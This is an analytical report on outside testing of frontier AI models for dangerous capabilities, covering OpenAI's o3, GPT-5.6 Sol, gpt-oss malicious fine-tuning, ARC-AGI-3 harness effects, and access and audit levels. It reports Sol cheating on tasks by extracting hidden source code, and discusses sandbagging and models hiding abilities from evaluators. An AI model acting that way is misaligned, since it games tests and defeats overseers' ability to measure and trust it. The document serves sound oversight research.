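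For o3, OpenAI reported "custom post-training" and gave the version without refusals as its example. Removing refusals gets a model to answer, but it doesn't train the model on the dangerous task. The experiments with locked models and UK AISI's game suggest that testing a model without refusals is a poor substitute for the tests OpenAI had promised.

In the discussion of Adler's essay, one participant objected that a model's most capable version doesn't exist at release, because people later build better scaffolds and specialised versions. Another agreed but noted that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. A developer could test these versions without predicting what outsiders will invent.

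Cost is a better objection, since each of these tests needs its own training data, computing power and outside experts. A company could reasonably decide to spend the money on other tests, but then it should openly withdraw its promise.

OpenAI replied that no standard requires steps such as fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods transparently. The reply, as reported by The Decoder, leaves unclear whether OpenAI had run the promised tests on its newer models. In the same month, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Adler welcomed the update overall but pointed out that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Since o3 was the first model OpenAI released under the new version, the complaint about a broken promise applies mainly to earlier models such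 as o1 and o3-mini.

OpenAI may have skipped the tests, or it may have run them and not published the results. If it skipped them, their cost would be enough to explain why. A few months later, when it was about to publish a model's weights, OpenAI fine-tuned that model for harmful uses, so it could run such tests when it thought them necessary. Weakening a written requirement is more clearly deliberate than anything in the other cases, but a company can choose a cheaper test without aiming for a lower score. Only internal discussions could show that OpenAI had that aim, and no such evidence has appeared.

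### Testing before release in 2026

By June 2026 outside testers had better access to OpenAI's models. METR (2026) evaluated the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's new flagship, and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safety restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw written reasoning. For o3, OpenAI had reported only that METR saw no sign of sandbagging in the model's outputs, where sandbagging would not necessarily show.

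| | GPT-4 (2023) | o3 and o4-mini (2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version METR or ARC tested | Early versions | Earlier checkpoints | Final version and a "railfree" one |
| Fine-tuning by the outside tester | Not allowed | None reported | None reported |
| Length of the test | Not stated | 15 days | Not stated |
| Publication | No right to disclose findings | Public report | Public report, which OpenAI had to approve |

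Better access did not produce a better measurement. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
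|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. The usual method may well give too low a number, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR adds that the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Better instructions might therefore have reduced the cheating, so the problem is partly one of elicitation, and more days of the same testing would not have solved it.

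METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI provided. That is a sensible way to handle a failed measurement, but relying on the developer's own scores made the check less independent.

It is harder to say whether testers had more time. OpenAI claims that it put the GPT-5.6 models through its "most extensive evaluation period yet" before general release, using both human attackers and automated tests. At the US government's request, it had first offered them to a small group of trusted partners (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026)). A staged release like this gives testers extra weeks before the public gets access. But the claim covers OpenAI's testing as a whole, so it doesn't show that METR had more than the 15 days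 it spent on o3 and o4-mini.

Outsiders can now publish more than in 2023, with the developer's permission. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with assessors. Assessors must get written approval before they publish their work, and anything they learn from an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews the texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it offers assessors payment that never depends on the results. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free access to models (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*).

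METR accepted the same condition for its November 2025 report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and for its report on Sol. It understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, much as it did after the GPT-4 pilot.

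Such reports have also become rarer. METR lists nine model evaluations dated 2025 but only two dated 2026, for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in early September, is not on the list. METR also spent part of 2026 assessing the risks of developers' internal use of AI.

In its report on Sol, METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR does not believe that testers can tell whether a model misbehaves less or just hides it better by examining it before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

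## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of its open-weight model

On 5 August 2025, four months after Steven Adler complained about missing tests of fine-tuned models, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It had first trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and measured how capable it became. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this training "malicious fine-tuning".

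Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this rate describes only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi writes that the historical way of dealing with such problems was to ignore them.

OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, dangerous training material and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which a real attacker might not have. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's safety policy, because they thought the model was far below that threshold and that a little more training would hardly bring it closer.

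### Biology

The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained it to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it biology questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, the model had been furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

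Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The table gives the models' scores on four tests, in per cent. The first test covers practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, and the second asks long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. ProtocolQA asks what went wrong in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench does the same with unpublished procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work.

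| Model | Practical knowledge | Weapons questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before fine-tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Web browsing added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology training added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
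| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, no refusals, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Most of the improvement on the weapons questions came from removing refusals. The original model scored zero because it would not answer, so its score did not measure its knowledge. Browsing added about 8 points on practical knowledge. The special biology training, which most resembles what Adler had asked for, added at most 4.6 points on any of the four tests.

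SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. Across SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. In virology, more training lowered the score, from 42.2% with the model's refusals removed to 38.2% with browsing added and 36.4% after the biology training. A worst-case estimate should therefore use the highest-scoring version for each test, which isn't always the last one trained.

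OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models it tested or let them browse, although it used special prompts to get around their refusals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that testing them this way underestimates what those models could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to what was already available, so the bias works against OpenAI.

The case that gpt-oss added little danger also depended on timing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study, and only then could OpenAI point to several open models at about the same level. A company that judges each release by what is already public could contribute to a long series of small increases in risk that together cross a threshold. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and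 say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

### Hacking

For the second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and gave it a command line, standard attack tools and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

The training made little difference. The score on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and ended 3 percentage points below o3's. On five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack unaided. (The paper implies that hints sometimes led to success, while the model card says that no model succeeded even with them.)

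Wallace and colleagues suggest three reasons for the small effect. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped little, because the fine-tuned model didn't try it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up too soon, rather than from weak hacking skills, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in the general skills needed to avoid such mistakes.

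The researchers also tried fine-tuning on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither added more than 4 points. More attempts per puzzle would have raised the score, but they estimated that the model would need 367 to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws on private machines might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system would probably be noticed first.

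### The threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the "High" threshold, concerns severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

Much of the argument relies on the fine-tuned model generally doing worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High". The two were close on practical knowledge, where gpt-oss is one point ahead in the paper's text but o3 is ahead in the model card and the table above. In biology, the comparison is only as good as o3's own rating, which was only narrowly below "High". o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, with ProtocolQA the only exception (METR, 2025).

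OpenAI also had to correct ProtocolQA. In April, o3 with browsing had beaten the median expert's score of 42%. METR reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. In the August results, o3 scored 39.2%. Better testing lowered the score here, because finding an answer online doesn't show that a model can work it out.

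The condition from the start of this report, s + g < T, gives OpenAI's margin. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% as an indicative threshold. The fine-tuned model scored 25.7%, so it stayed below the threshold if a capable attacker could add less than 10.7 points. All of OpenAI's fine-tuning had added only 2.7 points. On ProtocolQA, the margin was 13.8 points if the threshold is the median expert's score, and 25.8 points if it is the stronger expert's 54%.

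Those margins are fairly comfortable, though OpenAI did not try everything. Wallace and colleagues say that larger training sets and more elaborate scaffolds, among other methods, might have improved performance further. An attacker could also restore the data OpenAI left out of the model's original training, when it filtered hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. However, the researchers found that o4-mini, which was trained without this halving, did about as well in biology, so restoring that text might not help much.

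The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which had proved unreliable on its own in the experiments with models trained to hide an ability. Small gains from this kind of training would therefore not have ruled out hidden abilities in gpt-oss, though there is no sign that it had any.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method before the release. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method. The reviewers could also question OpenAI's researchers in a session that lasted one hour, according to the model card.

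OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The recommendations also had to concern catastrophic risk and address either elicitation or further tests. These limits kept the review useful for an imminent release but ruled out slow work, such as spending months collecting expert training material. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

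METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It asked OpenAI to train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA and to check that test's reliability. It also asked for figures that separated refusals from real inability, results for different numbers of attempts, and a clearer account of the attacker's money, skills and data. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out all five of these requests. The biggest addition to the training was a set of laboratory procedures with errors inserted by o3.

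In its sixth urgent request, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it uses a holistic process to weigh test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", or thresholds fixed in advance, for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. OpenAI lists clarifying its criteria among the recommendations it implemented, but METR considers that recommendation only partly addressed.

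That may explain why METR's table adds up to 8 recommendations carried out while OpenAI reported 9. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven proposals on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of 12 urgent ones. It gave reasons for declining the other three:

- It did not apply best-of-N scaffolding to every test, because it expected little further gain.
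- It kept ProtocolQA among its criteria despite the test's limitations, because dropping it would have left a major gap.
- It did not calculate how well an attacker could do by using a closed model and turning to gpt-oss whenever the closed model refused. Its closed models already answered most of the test questions, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so it thought the result would tell it little.

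The last reason holds for the tests, but they leave a realistic kind of misuse unmeasured. An attacker would ask for dangerous help, which closed models are much more likely to refuse.

METR could therefore say that OpenAI had improved its elicitation, but it couldn't check the final step from the scores to the rating. It also wasn't free to describe everything it had seen, because its non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve its text. METR had originally mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper on the disputed question of criteria, but OpenAI had it remove the passage because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. Its summary appeared on 23 October, eleven weeks after the weights were released, although the model card had described the outside recommendations on the day of release.

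METR also ran its own tests of gpt-oss-120b, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). Outsiders don't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model.

### Why published weights call for harder testing

A company that keeps a model's weights private can respond to misuse by adding filters, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. OpenAI permanently gave up that control over gpt-oss when it published the weights. In comments to the US government on open weights, OpenAI said it had once chosen to offer a model through its own servers because it could not adjust access to a published model that proved harmful.

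For the invented company in the incentive argument, full testing costs $65 million on average, including the safeguards it adds after a high score, and prevents $200 million of expected harm to society. If the company keeps the model closed and could prevent 80% of that harm without testing, by reacting to early signs of misuse, testing beforehand would prevent only the remaining $40 million, which is less than it costs. If the company publishes the weights, it can't react later, so testing would prevent the full $200 million. This calculation assumes that misuse gives some warning, and control over a closed model is worth much less if the first sign is the catastrophe itself.

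Open weights also change the developer's incentives. After a high score, the developer can't rely on monitoring to make the release safe, because an attacker can run the weights without it. It may have to give up the release, which makes a low score more attractive. But a weak test is also easier to expose, because anyone with the skill and money can fine-tune the published model and report a higher score. Outsiders can rarely do this with a closed model.

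OpenAI and METR left out of the study the risk that someone could misuse a version of gpt-oss that others had already retrained for legitimate work. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains the model and publishes the result for others to build on. The start-up might have more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and the next user would benefit from its work without paying for it.

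### Stolen weights and customers who fine-tune

A thief with a closed model's weights can remove its refusals and train it just as a user of gpt-oss can, so the case for harder testing depends on how likely theft is. In the example, let p be the chance that someone steals the weights and the company can then no longer prevent any of the harm. Full testing prevents expected harm of 40 + 160p million dollars, which exceeds its cost of 65 million once p is above about 16%, so theft can justify open-weight testing for a closed model even when it is unlikely. A thief may keep the weights private, so that fewer people can misuse them, but someone able to steal from a leading AI company may also be unusually able to exploit them.

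The main objection is cost. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a budget in the millions for one model, and a large closed model would be more expensive to train. The gpt-oss results partly support this objection, because the cheaper steps brought most of the gains. OpenAI already takes the first of those steps with some closed models. It says it used the same kind of training to remove refusals from ChatGPT agent, and in June 2026 it gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

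Developers should at least test closed models without refusals, because someone who stole the model would not face refusals for long. In a later round of tests, SecureBio found that two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology collections. It had to correct their scores for this before comparing them with another model.

Training on the dangerous subject itself is harder to demand for every release. It makes most sense when a model without refusals scores close to a threshold, as o3 did in biology, because a few more points could change the rating. It also makes sense when the score is surprisingly low for a model of that size, because fine-tuning improved performance far more in experiments with deliberately hidden abilities than it did with gpt-oss.

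Customers who fine-tune a closed model through the developer's own service are a less extreme case, because they never hold the weights and the developer can inspect their training data and cut them off. But Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model on ordinary science or computer security can also give it dangerous abilities, and a filter that looks for harmful examples may miss this. The developer could test what dangerous abilities the service adds by fine-tuning the model through it, under the same limits and filters as customers.

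## Giving outside assessors the developer's own tools

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4) tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's own harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's methods for managing long tasks. An assessor with only the foundation's harness would have underestimated the model's score by about 37 points.

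The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. The score compares how many moves a model needs with how many people need. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's models alike and carries forward only the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and it replaces the history with a summary when the conversation grows too long ("compaction").

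| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The assessor could not have closed this gap by spending more. The adapter was cheaper at every level of effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the neutral harness at maximum effort.

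OpenAI had explained the cause two months earlier, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff read Sol's attempts and found two problems with the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI added that it had previously traced low scores on a public test to a generic harness.

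ARC Prize had a good reason to use a neutral harness, which let it compare companies' models under identical conditions. But a test for dangerous capabilities has to use whatever works best, because an attacker would. Any programmer could switch on OpenAI's two settings, so outsiders mainly lacked the knowledge that the settings mattered so much. If a tool existed only inside the company, an assessor would lack the tool as well.

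ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous abilities, and its games have fixed rules and definite goals. A test made up of separate questions would probably depend much less on the harness, because the model would have no long history to lose. OpenAI also wanted a high score. It investigated Sol's result, published the remedy and promoted Astra's performance on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The company would have less reason to look for a fault in an outsider's harness if the low score were on a test of bioweapons knowledge.

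### What a developer could share

Given the ARC-AGI-3 result, scaffolds are the obvious tools for a developer to share. The developer could lend assessors the software, or just tell them which settings its own staff use.

A fine-tuning pipeline is the software, training data and computing set-up that a company uses to retrain its models. OpenAI used its own pipeline when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful uses. An outside assessor who had permission to fine-tune the same model, but could only upload a file of examples, would probably get a weaker result.

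Assessors also need versions of the model that don't refuse requests, and a way to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Reading the model's raw reasoning helps them tell whether it refused, gave up or didn't know the answer. However, a model can use its reasoning without assessors being able to read it. The adapter kept Astra's reasoning from move to move, but ARC Prize could not see what it contained.

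Testers also benefit from access to log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 100 tries on average, a tester who samples it 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer. With log-probabilities, the tester can directly calculate the chance of a short, fixed answer. This method is less helpful for computer programs, because a correct program can be written in many ways.

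Assessors could use the developer's internal test results to judge how good their own elicitation is. If an assessor gets 35% on a set of tasks and learns that the company got 60%, it knows it has missed something. Companies sometimes offer a statement instead of the results. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

Computing power matters too. The twelve runs in the table cost about $359,000 altogether, for one model on one test.

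### Levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels, each including everything in the one before it. They wanted to give a concrete meaning to the "appropriate" access that a European code of practice promises outside evaluators.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
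|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, several versions from training, a version without refusals, raw reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the assessor's data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words | Settings used when the model runs, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
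| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal activity, fine-tuning towards a goal the assessor defines | Scaffold design, full internal test reports and transcripts, make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days |

An assessor with AL1 access would not mistake a refusal for inability, as someone might have done when gpt-oss scored zero on weapons questions. But it could easily reproduce the low ARC-AGI-3 score, because the running settings come only with AL2 and the scaffold design only with AL3. It would also probably miss an ability that a developer had trained the model to hide, since UK AISI's blue team found almost no reliable way to detect hidden abilities without training the models.

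AL2 adds fine-tuning, which can recover many hidden abilities if the assessor has good examples of the task. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer this level now, and note that OpenAI has previously let outsiders fine-tune on their own data. AL3 gives a full view of the model's internals, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside assessor that had tried this on a closed model. That view might help an assessor find sandbagging by the model, though the methods for this are still unreliable.

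Existing practice falls furthest short on time. Twenty business days is four weeks, but METR had 15 days with o3, and the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues argue that assessors with so little time can usually find only obvious problems, and that giving them more documents hardly helps if they don't have time to read them. Log-probabilities can save some time by reducing the number of samples a tester needs. A drawback of longer testing is that the developer may change the model before release.

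These levels can make up for a developer's shortage of time, since outsiders get weeks of their own to raise the score. They are much less useful for finding out why the developer's score was low. Only the internal reports and transcripts at AL3 could help explain this, and even those may not record who decided to stop testing, or why. The levels also don't specify any computing power for assessors, and the right to fine-tune may be of little use without it.

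### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how confident an auditor can be in its conclusion about a company. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any intentional concealment |
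| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy work, selective reporting of results | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

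An assessor can rate high on one scale and low on the other. For example, an assessor who had complete access to a model's internals for three weeks but no conversations with staff would learn a lot about the model and little about the company.

Brundage and colleagues borrow the distinction between error and fraud from financial auditing. Auditors at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, may find mistakes but can't count on finding deliberate deception. At AAL-1, they mostly take the company's word for what it did. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of its tests, read its release checklists and decision records, and interview staff from several departments. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could hope to tell carelessness from an honest shortage of time. For example, the auditor might find that testers had asked for two more weeks and managers had refused, or that nobody had noticed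 a missing technique.

An AAL-2 auditor would also confirm that the model it tested is the one the company deploys. The Alignment Research Center could not have confirmed this for GPT-4, because it had tested only early versions. Brundage and colleagues warn of a related mistake, "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a well-controlled flagship model and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company, such as a version customised for one client.

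A developer that trained its model to score low would probably go undetected at AAL-1. It might also go undetected at AAL-2 if it kept the work out of the records that auditors sampled. At AAL-3, auditors could examine any system or decision and would have continuous access to internal messages about safety, so hiding the work would require many employees to keep quiet and leave no trace. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027, and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and funders began investing soon.

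This scale does not account well for model sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to look for it using access to the model's internals, but UK AISI's blue team had full access to the weights and most of its verdicts were still wrong. Even at AAL-4, an auditor could establish that a company had been completely honest about its tests without anyone, including the company, knowing the model's real ability.

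### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its central requirement as "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends that assessors see system prompts, information about training, earlier internal results and known weaknesses, where relevant.

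Much of AEF-1 protects the assessor's independence. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment must not depend on the results, and assessors must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Even with better tools, an assessor might test gently to keep a client, which would produce low scores. These rules reduce that incentive but don't remove it, since an assessor may still hope for future work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company being audited.

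AEF-1's access requirement depends on what is being tested, which makes it more flexible than a fixed list but also easier to satisfy only nominally, since a developer and an assessor can disagree about what is "sufficient". The Forum recommends fine-tuning access where the model's users can fine-tune it. That is reasonable for estimating what ordinary customers could do. But with a closed model that nobody outside can retrain, an assessor limited to prompts would learn little about hidden abilities or about what a thief could do with the weights.

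AEF-1 would help most against careless or superficial outside testing. It would do little to expose a developer's deliberate concealment, because an assessor that meets minimum conditions still relies heavily on what the developer chooses to provide.

### Reviewing the elicitation record

Outsiders can also check how hard a company tried to bring out a model's abilities without running the model themselves. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers document this work, called elicitation, and submit the report, with transcripts of individual test runs, to independent reviewers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The one in the paper is that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, and it fails if the testers did not bring out the model's full ability.

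When the likely attacker is highly skilled, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep revising their prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning on practice tasks until they see no more accidental failures and further work brings little improvement. They also want testers to watch public leaderboards for techniques they haven't tried.

A record of intermediate scores would let a reviewer apply this rule. The invented company in the hacking example scored 20% after one week and 35% after three, and a reviewer would need both scores to see that performance was still improving when the testers stopped. The record should also list the methods the testers considered and dropped, with reasons. Such a record would have made the techniques missing from Anthropic's 2024 testing easy to notice, and a reason that mentioned a launch date would suggest that the testers were short of time.

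Transcripts can reveal faults that a summary hides, as Sol's did for OpenAI. They help less when a model imitates a weaker one well, as Cedar did in UK AISI's game.

Goemans and colleagues divide under-elicitation into insufficient effort by testers and strategic underperformance by the model, and they assume without support that these cover every important source. A developer that tests weakly on purpose would fall under insufficient effort, and a reviewer could spot the weakness without knowing the motive. One that instead trains its model to fail would fit neither category well. Its elicitation record could be thorough and truthful about the tests, because the hiding took place earlier, in training.

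They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model is bad at. An elicitation record would not reveal this, because testers can try hard on the wrong tasks, so reviewers have to examine the choice of tasks too. They now seem to have been too confident in fine-tuning as evidence against sandbagging by the model. In later experiments by Ryd and colleagues, fine-tuning recovered much less of a model's performance when the model could tell training from deployment.

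### Watching the developer run the test

If a developer is unwilling to lend its tools, its engineers could run the tests with the in-house scaffold while outside assessors watch. The assessors would choose the tasks and receive the complete results. This would have avoided the low ARC-AGI-3 score, because OpenAI's staff would have switched on the settings they normally use.

Observers could prevent a company from repeating a test and reporting only the run it liked. They could also spot refusals that the software counted as failures, or ask for a second attempt with a different prompt. They would see if the testers were short of time, but they would be working to the same deadline.

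Observers would have trouble knowing what the company's engineers had left out. A company that wanted a low score could bring its second-best scaffold, and the session would look professional. Observers could ask for the scaffold behind the company's advertised programming scores, since the company has a strong incentive to make that one good. But they would still learn nothing about an ability that the developer had trained the model to hide or that the model was hiding on its own.

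The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supply expertise. Observing a developer's tests is a good way to confirm a claim, but the methods are still the developer's.

Observers also have to know that they are watching the right model. For countries that want to check each other's models, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. It could confirm that the weights under test match the ones in use, but not that the approved test is a good one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips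 could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, though a company's assessors may not need that much protection.

### Secrets, leaks and cost

Developers have secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and that scaffolds and training data contain methods a competitor would like to copy. An assessor who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

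Other industries handle similar problems with secure rooms and "clean teams". Before a merger, for instance, a small group may study the other company's confidential figures if its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI assessors could likewise work at the developer's offices on its monitored computers, using temporary accounts that open only the files they need. These measures protect documents better than ideas, because assessors will still remember how a scaffold works after they leave. Non-disclosure agreements and waiting periods before an assessor joins a competitor reduce the risk that those ideas will spread.

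Confidentiality can also hide weak testing. OpenAI used its agreement with METR to remove a passage about changes between drafts of its gpt-oss study. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. This helps only if the developer cannot redact the conclusion.

Leaked weights would do more harm than leaked documents, but assessors can do nearly everything in these proposals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can send prompts, upload training examples and read some of the model's internal activity through a controlled connection. The version of the model without refusals may be a greater risk, because a dishonest assessor, or someone who broke into an assessor's account, could use it to plan an attack. Developers can limit that risk by having assessors work on site and by logging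 every request.

Assessors also need to keep their questions secret, because a company that sees them can prepare its next model for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the developer can neither observe nor influence the test. Assessors lose this protection when the developer observes the test. Some software can protect both sides' secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one such system on secure chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

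The cost is small compared with the stakes in the invented example from the incentive argument, where society gained $135 million from a full test and $34 million from a token one. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, it pays for itself if it raises the chance of a full test by one percentage point. The developer would still prefer the token test. Staff time may be a more serious constraint than money, because the engineers who understand the scaffolds are busy with the next release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with assessors and using common standards so that each contract takes less negotiation.

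### Depending on the developer's tools

An assessor who uses a developer's scaffold will also miss any capabilities that the scaffold fails to bring out. After the Sol result, OpenAI advised anyone comparing models to rely on tests that use its recommended settings. That is sensible advice for customers, who will use those settings, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it would give partial control of the measurement to the company with the most to lose from a high score.

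Assessors can reduce this dependence by running both their own harness and the developer's on the same tasks and publishing both results. ARC Prize now does this on its leaderboard. The score from the assessor's neutral harness remains useful for comparing companies, and the higher of the two scores is the better lower bound on what the model can do. Testing Astra at maximum effort with both harnesses cost about $43,000.

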